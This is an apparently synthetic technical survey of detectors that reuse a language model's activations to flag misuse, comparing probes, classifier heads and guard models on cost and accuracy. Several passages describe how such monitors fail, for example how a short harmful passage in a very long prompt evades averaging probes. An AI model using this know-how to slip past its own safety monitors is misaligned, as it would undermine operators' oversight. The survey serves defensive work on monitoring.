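# Classifier heads and adapters that reuse a language model's own activations to detect misuse

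## What a language model computes and which parts a detector can reuse

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run detectors, which check prompts and answers for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. A detector is a separate check that scores each prompt or exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the answer or send the case for a slower, more careful examination.

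Misuse detectors range from frozen linear probes to guard models. A *frozen linear probe* applies a short formula to numbers that the language model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. A *guard model* is a second language model that processes the text again from the beginning, which can take as much computation as running the *served model*, the one that answers users. Researchers have built many designs in between, including small trained networks, retrained final layers and low-rank adapters, hoping to approach a guard model's accuracy with computation closer to a probe's. How much each design can save depends on the order in which a language model does its arithmetic.

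### From tokens to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the length of that list is the model's width. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer revises every token's vector to reflect more of the context. These revised vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's *activations*, also known as hidden states. A model with 40 layers and a width of 5,000 produces 40,000 vectors, or 200 million numbers, for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model uses the last layer's vector for the last token to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

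Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts: a small network that processes each token's vector separately, and attention, which carries information from one token to another. For each token, attention multiplies the activation vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Because a token in these models draws only on itself and earlier tokens, later text leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged.

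To produce the next token, a language model needs only the newest token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which have not changed since it first computed them. Serving software keeps these in memory, in the *KV cache*, so that the model processes only one new token at each step. The model fills the cache during the *prefill* phase, when it processes the whole prompt in parallel, and then adds tokens one by one during the *decode* phase. The cache contains no information beyond what is in the activations, because keys and values are fixed projections of them. In the experiments of *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), models that recomputed everything from scratch produced identical tokens. A cache entry is valid only for the weights and text it was computed from.

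### The probe and the guard model

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a probability of harm with the logistic formula

p(harm) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, developers run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the served model, record the activations and fit w and b. The served model's weights don't change, which is what "frozen" means. A probe can use one layer or several. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the vectors of all layers into one long h, and the probe still needs negligible computation. The paper reports that such a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for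 one pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

The formula scores each token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining those scores into one for the whole prompt, and a poor rule can make the probe fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A version that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2 percent, but it raised false alarms on 13.6 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for plain averaging.

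Most guard models, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues trained typical guard models for comparison in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025). Each model receives the text and an instruction to say whether it is harmful. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

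A separate guard model has its own weights, so it needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the text through all its layers. If it is about as capable as the served model, it can double the cost of serving, as Kramár and colleagues point out. They put their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. Operators can use a smaller guard model, but the early Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's guard models, still added 23 to 25 percent to the cost of serving.

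### Where sharing stops

The activations form a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell depends on the cells below it, in its own column and in the columns to its left. Changing the weights of layer 20 therefore changes every cell from layer 20 upwards and leaves the cells below unchanged. Changing the text at token 300 changes every cell from token 300 onwards, at all layers. A detector can share the served model's computation only up to the point where its weights or input text first differ from the served model's, and it has to compute the rest separately. The detector's *branch point* is the layer after which its weights differ from the served model's.

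Serving software enforces the same rule. The widely used engine vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks and labels each block with a code computed from its tokens, everything before them and the identity of any adapter in use (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, 2025). It reuses a block only if the whole label matches.

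A detector can reuse the served model's activations at a token only if all the text up to that token is the same. Guard models commonly get their instruction before the prompt. If a detector did this with the served model's own weights, its activations would differ from the first token, so Krishna and colleagues left the instruction out of all their activation-reading designs. A question placed after the prompt leaves the earlier cells unchanged, so the detector has to compute only the added tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied only prompt classifiers, partly because these receive the same text as the served model. A classifier that reads an answer without the preceding prompt could not reuse any of the served model's activations, even with identical weights.

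How much of the served model's computation a detector can reuse depends partly on whether it changes the model's weights. A *classification head* is a small trained network, somewhat larger than a linear probe, that converts finished activations into a harm score. It changes neither the weights nor the text, so it reuses the entire pass and adds only its own few operations. A *side network* also reuses the entire pass. It runs beside the served model and takes in activations from many layers as the model computes them. It has its own layers but never writes anything back into the served model's, so the computation it adds depends only on its size.

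To retrain the last k of L layers as a detector, the developer copies those k layers, trains the copies to classify and leaves the originals to answer users. The two versions share the first L − k layers, so the detector adds about k/L of the computation in a full pass. When Krishna and colleagues duplicated the final two of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, to steer its answers rather than to detect misuse, they counted 6.28 percent more operations, close to the 6.25 percent that 2/32 predicts.

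A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, adds to a weight matrix W the product BA of two thin matrices, which together hold far fewer numbers than W. Training changes only B and A. Developers normally put adapters on every layer, so the keys and values differ from the served model's from the first layer up. Even though the adapter is small, using it on text that the served model has already processed means running that text through all the layers again, unless the adapter is of a special kind, such as Activated LoRA, that doesn't change the keys and values of the earlier text.

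### Counting operations

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. This count excludes the embedding table, where the model looks up its first vectors, and attention's comparisons between tokens. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same count to models that output a single score. Computing one number from a vector of width d takes 2d operations by this count.

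A served model with 14 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 5,000 needs about 28 billion operations per token. A probe on all layers needs 2 × 40 × 5,000 = 400,000 operations per token, and one retrained layer needs about 700 million, a fortieth of the full pass.

| Detector | Added operations per token | Share of the served model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all 40 layers | 400,000 | 0.0014% |
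| One retrained layer | 0.7 billion | 2.5% |
| Guard model with 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 7.1% |
| Low-rank adapter on every layer | 28 billion | 100% |

A single retrained layer takes 1,750 times as many operations as the probe, and three retrained layers take slightly more than the small guard model. Reuse on that scale is worthwhile only if the top layers of a large model classify better than a whole small model does with the same number of operations. The full adapter pass takes as many operations as a guard model the size of the served model, so any advantage it has over that guard model must come from something other than reduced computation.

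Leaving attention out of the estimate matters little for short texts but makes it misleadingly low for long ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the number of operations attention adds per token as 2 × layers × context length × width. For this model, that is 2 billion at a context of 5,000 tokens and 24 billion at 60,000. The retrained layer and the adapter pass also need more operations per token as the context grows, but the probe does not.

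### Four kinds of cost

"Efficiency" can refer to at least four quantities. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers tend to report one or two of these measures and assume that the rest change with them. They showed that the ranking of two models can reverse depending on the measure used. There are many such cases among detectors.

The number of *trainable parameters* determines how much a developer has to train, store and ship. Low-rank adapters have few of them, but this number has almost no effect on how much compute it takes to run an adapter.

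*Memory* use comes from the weights and the KV cache. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a guard model with a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes, whereas an adapter uses the served model's weights and adds little. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the KV cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama-3-70B takes up about 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, even with an arrangement that shrinks the cache eightfold. An ordinary low-rank adapter cannot use the served model's cache, so it needs a second cache of the same size to follow such a conversation turn by turn.

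The table above counts *operations*. These counts do not depend on the hardware, so they are useful for comparisons on paper, but they translate only loosely into *latency*, the time a user waits. Krishna and colleagues built a side network that added 0.84 percent to the operations at 1,000 tokens and about 5 percent to the running time. They had not optimised their code for speed and expect that the gap could shrink. Some of it may be inherent, because operation counts exclude the delay when one step must wait for another and the time spent moving data to and from memory, which is the main constraint during decoding.

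Latency also depends on where a detector runs. In their study of representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues note that a small guard model can check a prompt in parallel with the served model and need not delay the first word of the answer, whereas a question appended to the prompt occupies the served model. They add that a probe or a retrained layer is faster for checking answers, because it can score tokens as the served model produces them, while a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass.

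### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A detector outputs a score, and the operator sets the threshold that the score must reach before the system acts. At a given threshold, the *true positive rate* (or recall) is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term operating point for this pair of rates. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged.

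Most papers summarize this in a single number. *AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *F1* is calculated at a particular threshold and combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that end in a harmful answer reaching the attacker. It measures the whole system, because an attack that the detector misses still fails if the served model refuses.

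These figures are much worse on real traffic, because almost all of it is harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful and that a detector catches 95 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. The detector's F1 on this traffic is 0.02, compared with 0.97 at the same threshold on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

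AUROC can also mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including those no operator would use. A detector that scores 1 percent of harmless inputs above every harmful one and ranks everything else correctly has an AUROC of 0.99. So does a detector that scores 98 percent of harmful inputs above all harmless ones but cannot tell the remaining 2 percent from harmless text. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the first detector catches no attacks and the second catches 98 percent. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which covers attacks that plant false documents in a model's search results, treats this as an old lesson of computer security that evaluations still neglect.

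Developers run deployed detectors at very low false positive rates. Anthropic's early Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues give as one reason the system was hard to deploy. Its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flags 0.05 percent. For offline comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and then compare attack success rates. The earlier study of representation re-use replaced ordinary AUROC with a logarithmic-scale version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

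A low false positive rate holds only for the harmless inputs it was measured on. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as the classifier, it flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary coding requests but 14 percent of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports the same problem with classifiers that read activations. Their low rate of blocking harmless requests on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

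## Trained heads on the served model's hidden states

In a linear probe, each entry of the activation vector raises or lowers the score in proportion to its size, regardless of the other entries. The probe therefore cannot apply a rule such as "a chemical's name matters only if the user also asks for quantities", unless the served model has already computed that combination. A classification head can apply such a rule because it is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of linear layers with a simple non-linear function between them. Some heads also read from more layers than a typical probe does, or apply learned weights to the tokens.

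### ShieldHead: a score for every token

Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, attached an MLP to the last layer of a chat model, beside the component that predicts the next token. For token i, the MLP takes the final hidden state hᵢ and returns two probabilities, safe and unsafe:

pᵢ = softmax(MLP(hᵢ)).

Because hᵢ reflects the earlier tokens, the score applies to the text so far, not only to the latest word. In one of the paper's examples, "steal" gets a high risk score in the user's question and a low one in the answer, where it follows "not permissible to".

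The main difficulty in training such a head is that public datasets label whole prompts and responses, not tokens. Copying the label of a harmful response onto each of its tokens marks words like "the" and "are" as unsafe. Xuan and colleagues start from these copied labels and correct them during training. For each class they keep a prototype, which is a moving average of the hidden states that the head assigns to that class most confidently. Each token gets a score sᵢ = softmax(P·hᵢ) for its similarity to the two prototypes P, and its label Yᵢ moves towards that score:

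Yᵢ ← mYᵢ + (1 − m)sᵢ.

The constant m falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training, so the labels change slowly while the head is still unreliable. The training loss combines the errors at the last token of the prompt and of the response with a weighted error over all tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as the served model, token labels improved the head's average F1 on prompts only when they were corrected: it was 76.7 without token labels, 75.8 with uncorrected ones and 78.1 with corrected ones.

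ShieldHead was trained on 37,976 prompt-response pairs from WildGuardTrain, an open and largely synthetic dataset built for the guard model WildGuard. Training on the 8-billion-parameter model took less than an hour on four GPUs. With Gemma 2 9B as the served model, ShieldHead reached an average F1 of 79.3 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on two sets of responses. The best guard models in the comparison reached 78.0 and 84.1. The fairest comparison is with a version of WildGuard made by fine-tuning all of Gemma 2 9B on the same dataset. It scored 77.1 and 82.9, slightly below ShieldHead, which has about 1 percent as many trainable parameters.

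None of the five test sets comes from WildGuardTrain, so this is an out-of-distribution test, but a mild one because the sets cover familiar kinds of harm. The paper does not break the scores down by type of attack, and Xuan and colleagues call for further experiments on generalization. The difference between served models is also larger than the lead over the guard models. Replacing Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B lowered F1 on the response set SafeRLHF from 88.5 to 76.7.

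The five-layer head beat a one-layer version by 4.7 points of F1 on prompts and 5.0 on responses, and further layers brought no clear gain. The one-layer version is the paper's nearest comparison with a linear probe, since it tests nothing under that name. The head takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, while the 8-billion-parameter model takes 48 milliseconds to produce one.

There is weaker evidence that the individual token scores are accurate. Two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and the head's F1 on these tokens was 84.7. Because 1,745 of them were unsafe, a detector that flagged every token would have scored about 79.

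Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, object that a head like this scores each step of the answer separately, although the risk in a jailbroken answer builds up gradually. They found that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts lie close to those of harmless prompts and drift towards the harmful region only as the model writes its answer. Their detector, which has no trained head, measures whether each hidden state is closer to the average for 8,000 harmless instructions or the average for 10,000 malicious ones. It smooths the result over eight tokens and prompts the served model for a verdict when the risk stays high for three steps in a row. The whole system stopped 95 percent of attacks on average across 12 kinds of jailbreak. Liu and colleagues used the jailbreaks to choose which layers to read but not to fit the two regions, so their evaluation is a better test of unfamiliar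 attacks than any in *ShieldHead*. The result is also a reason to score answers as well as prompts. The evaluation is less informative about false alarms, because the reported rate of under 1.5 percent comes from 450 harmless prompts, too few to measure the false-alarm rates at which deployed detectors run.

### SIREN: selecting neurons from every layer

ShieldHead reads only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on each layer of Qwen3-4B and found that the middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79. Their detector, SIREN, therefore uses all layers. Developers build it in four steps.

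1. They run each labelled text through the frozen model and average each layer's activations over all tokens, which leaves one vector per layer.
2. They train a linear probe on each layer with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and so pushes most weights towards zero. They rank the vector's entries by the size of their weights and keep the smallest set whose share of the total weight exceeds a threshold η. Jiao and colleagues call these entries "safety neurons".
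3. They give each layer l a weight αₗ = (fₗ − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where fₗ is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0, which removes it.
4. They multiply the selected entries by their layer's weight, join them into one long vector and train an MLP on it.

The selection discards most of the model's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, a threshold of 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 entries, and one of 0.9 keeps 4,214. Discarding the rest makes the head smaller but hardly affects accuracy. On the two models tested, keeping every entry lowered F1 by 0.7 points on one and 0.1 on the other, compared with the best threshold. The layer weights added 1.3 points over equal weighting.

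Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with open guard models built from the same general-purpose models. The scores are macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts), averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Underlying model | Guard model | Guard model's F1 | SIREN's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3Guard | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama Guard 3 | 70.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard | 83.4 | 86.7 |
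| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 77.0 | 86.3 |

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks but used the guard models as published, so this pairing does not isolate the effect of the method, although the paper presents it that way. Benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful, and a detector trained on a benchmark's own labels learns its conventions. The results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this explanation for SIREN's lead. More than half of the total lead comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scores 91.2 and the guard model 78.3. The guard model scores higher on ToxicChat and WildGuard. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the guard models on the same seven training sets.

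The claim of 250 times fewer trainable parameters compares SIREN's 14 million on Qwen3-4B with the roughly 4 billion that the developers of Qwen3Guard-4B fine-tuned. Training fewer parameters reduces training compute and storage, but SIREN still needs the activations of the full 4-billion-parameter model. Running it adds almost no compute only if that model is already answering users. The paper also estimates that guard models take about four times as much compute to run as SIREN, assuming that they write a four-token verdict and reuse their KV cache perfectly. That ratio looks too high for prompts of ordinary length, because with a working cache, four extra tokens add less than 1 percent to the compute needed to read a 500-token prompt.

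Think was the only benchmark in the paper absent from SIREN's training data. It is a set of reasoning traces, the text some models write before they answer. Its creators gave harmful prompts to three reasoning models and had people label the output. SIREN beat the guard models on the traces of all three, by an average of 11.2 points among the 8-billion-parameter detectors. It also caught more harmful traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model designed to score text as it appears, even though SIREN had no training for that task. For this test, Jiao and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens so far.

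Both tests gave SIREN text in a new format. The paper describes the source prompts only as harmful and mentions no jailbreak type that was missing from the training data. These results are evidence that SIREN transfers from prompts and answers to reasoning traces, but they don't show whether it would detect a new way of disguising a request.

SIREN's best score is about 8 points above that of the best single-layer probe, but SIREN differs from that probe in reading all layers, selecting entries and applying a non-linear head. A linear probe on all layers, like the one on Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, would separate the benefit of the extra layers from that of the non-linear head, but the SIREN paper's published comparisons do not include one.

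### How much a non-linear function adds

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, ran a cleaner test. They kept the input the same, a single layer's activations averaged over the prompt, and changed only the function applied to it. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with the linear probe and adds terms of increasing degree:

s(z) = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to n and r from 1 to R.

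Here z is the averaged activation vector, and b, w, λ and u are trained. The first two terms are an ordinary probe. The terms with k = 2 depend on products of pairs of entries of z, those with k = 3 on products of three, and so on. A full table of weights for these products would be enormous, so the formula builds the terms of each degree from only R directions u. Oldfield and colleagues used polynomials of degree five with R = 64, which have about 0.005 percent as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B.

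The polynomial's terms were trained one degree at a time, and each was frozen before the next was added, so the polynomial still works as a classifier if an operator stops after any degree. The head can therefore run as a small cascade that computes the linear score first and adds the next term only if the estimated probability of harm is between τ and 1 − τ, where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. With suitable thresholds, the cascade came close to the full polynomial's accuracy while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the probe.

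The full polynomial was only slightly more accurate than the probe. On the test set of WildGuardMix, which includes WildGuardTrain, F1 rose from 88.03 to 88.86 for Gemma 3 27B, from 86.70 to 88.05 for gpt-oss-20b, from 83.24 to 84.48 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 85.53 to 85.57 for Qwen3-30B. An MLP of similar size did slightly worse than the polynomial on all four models. The test set has 1,725 prompts, so a one-point gain means at most about 20 more correct decisions. Oldfield and colleagues found larger gains, up to 10 percent in accuracy, for certain categories of harm on some models.

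Their results also compare validation and test scores, which bears more directly on unfamiliar inputs. On validation data, a random fifth of the training set, the linear probe on Gemma scored 97.83. It scored almost 10 points lower on the official test set, and the polynomial probe dropped by nearly as much. For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe's gain over the linear one shrank from 1.85 points on validation data to 0.04 on the test set. The polynomial's extra terms fitted the training distribution better, but little of that improvement carried over to the test set.

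### Choosing tokens as well as layers

SIREN and the polynomial classifier both average over tokens before applying the trained head. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) also trained the step that combines tokens. The served model produces a vector for each token at each layer. Their head combines the token vectors within each layer into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a single vector and applies a linear classifier to it. They tried three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one for both stages.

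*Direct pooling* takes the mean or maximum of each entry across the vectors, so only the final classifier needs training. A *scoring gate* gives each vector xᵢ a score sᵢ = tanh(w·xᵢ), turns the scores into weights with softmax and returns the weighted average. It needs one weight vector w per layer and one for the second stage, about 100,000 parameters in total for Llama 3.2 3B. *Self-attention* updates each vector using the others before pooling, as in a transformer layer. To keep this step small, Meyoyan and Del Corro shrink the vectors to a small fraction of their width, such as a sixteenth, but the head still has 35 million parameters.

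Meyoyan and Del Corro used WildGuardMix and the version of Llama 3.2 3B trained to follow instructions. Oldfield and colleagues used the same dataset with the base model, so the two studies allow a rough comparison between a more flexible function and a better choice of tokens.

| Head on Llama 3.2 3B | Source | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer, mean over tokens | Oldfield and colleagues | 83.2 |
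| MLP on the same vector | Oldfield and colleagues | 83.8 |
| Polynomial of degree five on the same vector | Oldfield and colleagues | 84.5 |
| Direct pooling over tokens and layers | Meyoyan and Del Corro | 82.8 |
| Scoring gate over tokens and layers | Meyoyan and Del Corro | 86.0 |
| Self-attention over tokens and layers | Meyoyan and Del Corro | 88.6 |

Making the function more flexible added about one point, while learning which tokens and layers to use added three to six. Using all layers without learned weights was no better than using one well-chosen layer. The self-attention head nearly matched the 88.9 scored by WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

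The ranking was the same when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained heads on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that includes some jailbreaks. Direct pooling scored 53.3, the scoring gate 64.8 and self-attention 72.9. Heads trained on ToxicChat itself had scored 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5, so the change of dataset lowered the score by about 20 points for direct pooling and 12 for self-attention. This is the best evidence among these papers that a larger head can perform better on unfamiliar data than a head close to a linear probe.

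Direct pooling is a weak stand-in for a good probe because it applies the same weights to every layer. The self-attention head appears to beat WildGuard's score of 70.8 on ToxicChat, but Meyoyan and Del Corro took that figure from another paper and restricted their own test to prompts with human labels. They also tried about 100 configurations for each dataset. ToxicChat's prompts come from a different source, but the dataset doesn't isolate new attack types, so a single F1 score can't show which of its jailbreaks the head caught.

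### MultiMax and very long prompts

Averaging can hide a few harmful tokens in a long prompt. Suppose a head gives each harmful token a score of +5 and each harmless token a score of −5, and an attacker places 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 100,000. The mean is −4.995, compared with −5 for a harmless prompt. The scoring gate does only a little better. Because tanh keeps its scores between −1 and 1, no token can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another, so the 50 harmful tokens can receive at most 0.4 percent of the total weight.

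Kramár and colleagues designed a family of heads called MultiMax for such prompts. In general, a head that pools by maximum over H learned directions has the form

score = Σₕ maxₜ(vₕ·yₜ),

where yₜ is the vector for token t after a small MLP, vₕ is the h-th direction, and the maximum runs over all tokens in the prompt. Each direction keeps its highest value wherever in the prompt that occurs. Adding harmless text cannot lower a maximum, so the 50 harmful tokens count as much among 100,000 as they would alone. Several directions also allow the head to combine evidence from different places, such as a target named at the beginning and an exploit requested at the end.

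Taking the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, about 10 percent of harmless prompts with 100,000 tokens would trigger the detector. The running-average probe in the Gemini tests had the same weakness. The head therefore has to give harmless tokens consistently low scores, which is hard to achieve because, as Kramár and colleagues note, training on long prompts is difficult even with strong infrastructure.

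They report that MultiMax classified long prompts more accurately than earlier designs, including MLP heads that average over tokens. An MLP can give each token a better score, but averaging still dilutes it. They also searched head designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes and revises programs, and found a head that outperformed the other baselines. Their best heads were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, and more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite. The improvement over a plain linear probe is large on long prompts, where the averaging probe had missed almost every attack. Because the gain comes from handling long prompts better, it gives no reason to expect better detection of a new kind of request in a short prompt.

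### A near-perfect score on WildJailbreak

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, reported the highest score of any head in this group. They trained six-layer MLPs on only the final-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B for the last token of the prompt. They give the size as 12.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes they list add up to 13.9 million. The heads had F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, and ran in less than a millisecond.

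The test on the first dataset, WildJailbreak, contained no jailbreaks, so the head's near-perfect score there does not show that it can detect them. WildJailbreak has 261,000 prompts in four groups: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, and adversarial versions of each, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Khatri and colleagues used only the plain groups, about 100,000 prompts, because they wanted to classify a prompt's intent, not detect adversarial attacks. They split these prompts at random into 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing.

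A score of 99.1 therefore shows that the final activation separates openly harmful requests from harmless ones when the training and test prompts come from the same collection. A linear probe might do equally well, but the paper doesn't test one, even though it concludes that the safety information is in "linearly separable form", which would make a probe sufficient. The paper also names adversarial prompts as the main threat and argues that an attacker without access to the activations cannot easily counter the detector. However, neither the training data nor the tests include WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, and the paper leaves adversarial robustness to future work.

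The other two scores are close to SIREN's on the same served model (83.8 on BeaverTails and 82.9 on Aegis 2.0). The two papers calculate F1 and prepare the data differently, so small gaps mean little. Still, a head that reads one token at one layer scored within about a point of one that draws on the whole model. When the training data come from the benchmark itself, the benchmark's labels may limit the score more than the head's design does.

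### HaloGuard 2.0: a linear head on a separate model

A small head can also be attached to a model used only to detect harm. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) put a linear head on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 800 million parameters, and trained the two together. The head has about 2,000 parameters, fewer than any of the MLPs above. Like ShieldHead, it scores each token of an answer as the answer appears. But it reads Qwen's activations rather than the served model's, so HaloGuard is a guard model by the definitions used here.

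HaloGuard's separate pass takes about 1.6 billion operations per token. That is 6 percent of the computation needed to run a served model with 14 billion parameters, and roughly nine times what ShieldHead needs on Llama 3.1 8B, where Meyoyan and Del Corro give its size as 91 million parameters. On one H100 GPU checking 64 answers at once, HaloGuard needs 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer. Because it runs separately, operators can use it with any served model, including one whose activations they cannot access, and need not retrain it when that model changes.

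Lenin and colleagues report a macro-average F1 of 83.6 on six response benchmarks, level with guard models five to ten times larger. Some caution is necessary because the benchmarks influenced the training data. The researchers sorted the detector's errors on those benchmarks into types and generated new training examples for each type, though they removed exact and near copies of the test items. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and testing on the other gave 83.3, but this split doesn't remove the benchmarks' influence on the training data. Even with that influence, the released model missed 30 percent of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

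The most useful finding from Lenin and colleagues is a fault in the first version of their detector, which they had trained on 478,532 responses. They conclude that it was judging the prompt and largely ignoring the answer. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers they had written, each with a safe answer and a harmful answer to the same prompt. The harmful answers began safely and became harmful partway through. The detector flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, neither in 40.4 percent, and never only the safe one. In the training data, 98 percent of harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the detector could achieve a low training loss without following how an answer developed.

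To correct this, they trained a copy on 106,043 more responses, with safe and harmful answers to the same prompts, and averaged its weights with the first version's. F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. Averaging undid some of the correction. In an earlier round, recall for harm that began partway through an answer was 72.6 percent for the corrected copy alone and 47.6 percent for the average, but the copy's overall F1 was lower.

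Heads on a served model could have the same fault, because their training data can have the same gap. Only 27 of ShieldHead's 16,674 training pairs with a harmless prompt have a harmful response, compared with 39 percent of the pairs with a harmful prompt. A head trained on this data has almost no examples of a harmless prompt followed by a harmful response, which is what a successful jailbreak looks like if its prompt passes for harmless.

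## Reusing the speculative-decoding layer as a classifier

Meyoyan and Del Corro's best head used attention to compare tokens, which required training 35 million parameters. Many deployed models already run a small attention layer on top of their own activations, which predicts the next few tokens so that the model can generate text faster. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turned this layer into a detector without changing its weights.

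### Drafting and verifying

Memory traffic, not arithmetic, usually limits decoding speed, so a forward pass that scores several tokens takes little more time than a pass that scores one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding, which uses this spare arithmetic capacity.

A lightweight draft model proposes γ tokens, and the served model processes all of them in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the served model gives it p, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft. It then subtracts the draft model's probabilities from the served model's, sets negative values to zero, rescales the result to sum to 1, and samples a replacement token from it. If it keeps the whole draft, the same pass yields one more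 token. These rules keep the output distribution exactly the same as without drafting, so a poor draft model wastes computation but does not make the answers worse.

If the served model accepts each of γ proposed tokens independently with probability α, one pass produces (1 − αᵞ⁺¹)/(1 − α) tokens on average. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is 3.69 tokens. The number of operations per token rises by 63 percent, even if drafting requires no computation. In tests on translation and summarization, Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster.

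### Two kinds of draft layer

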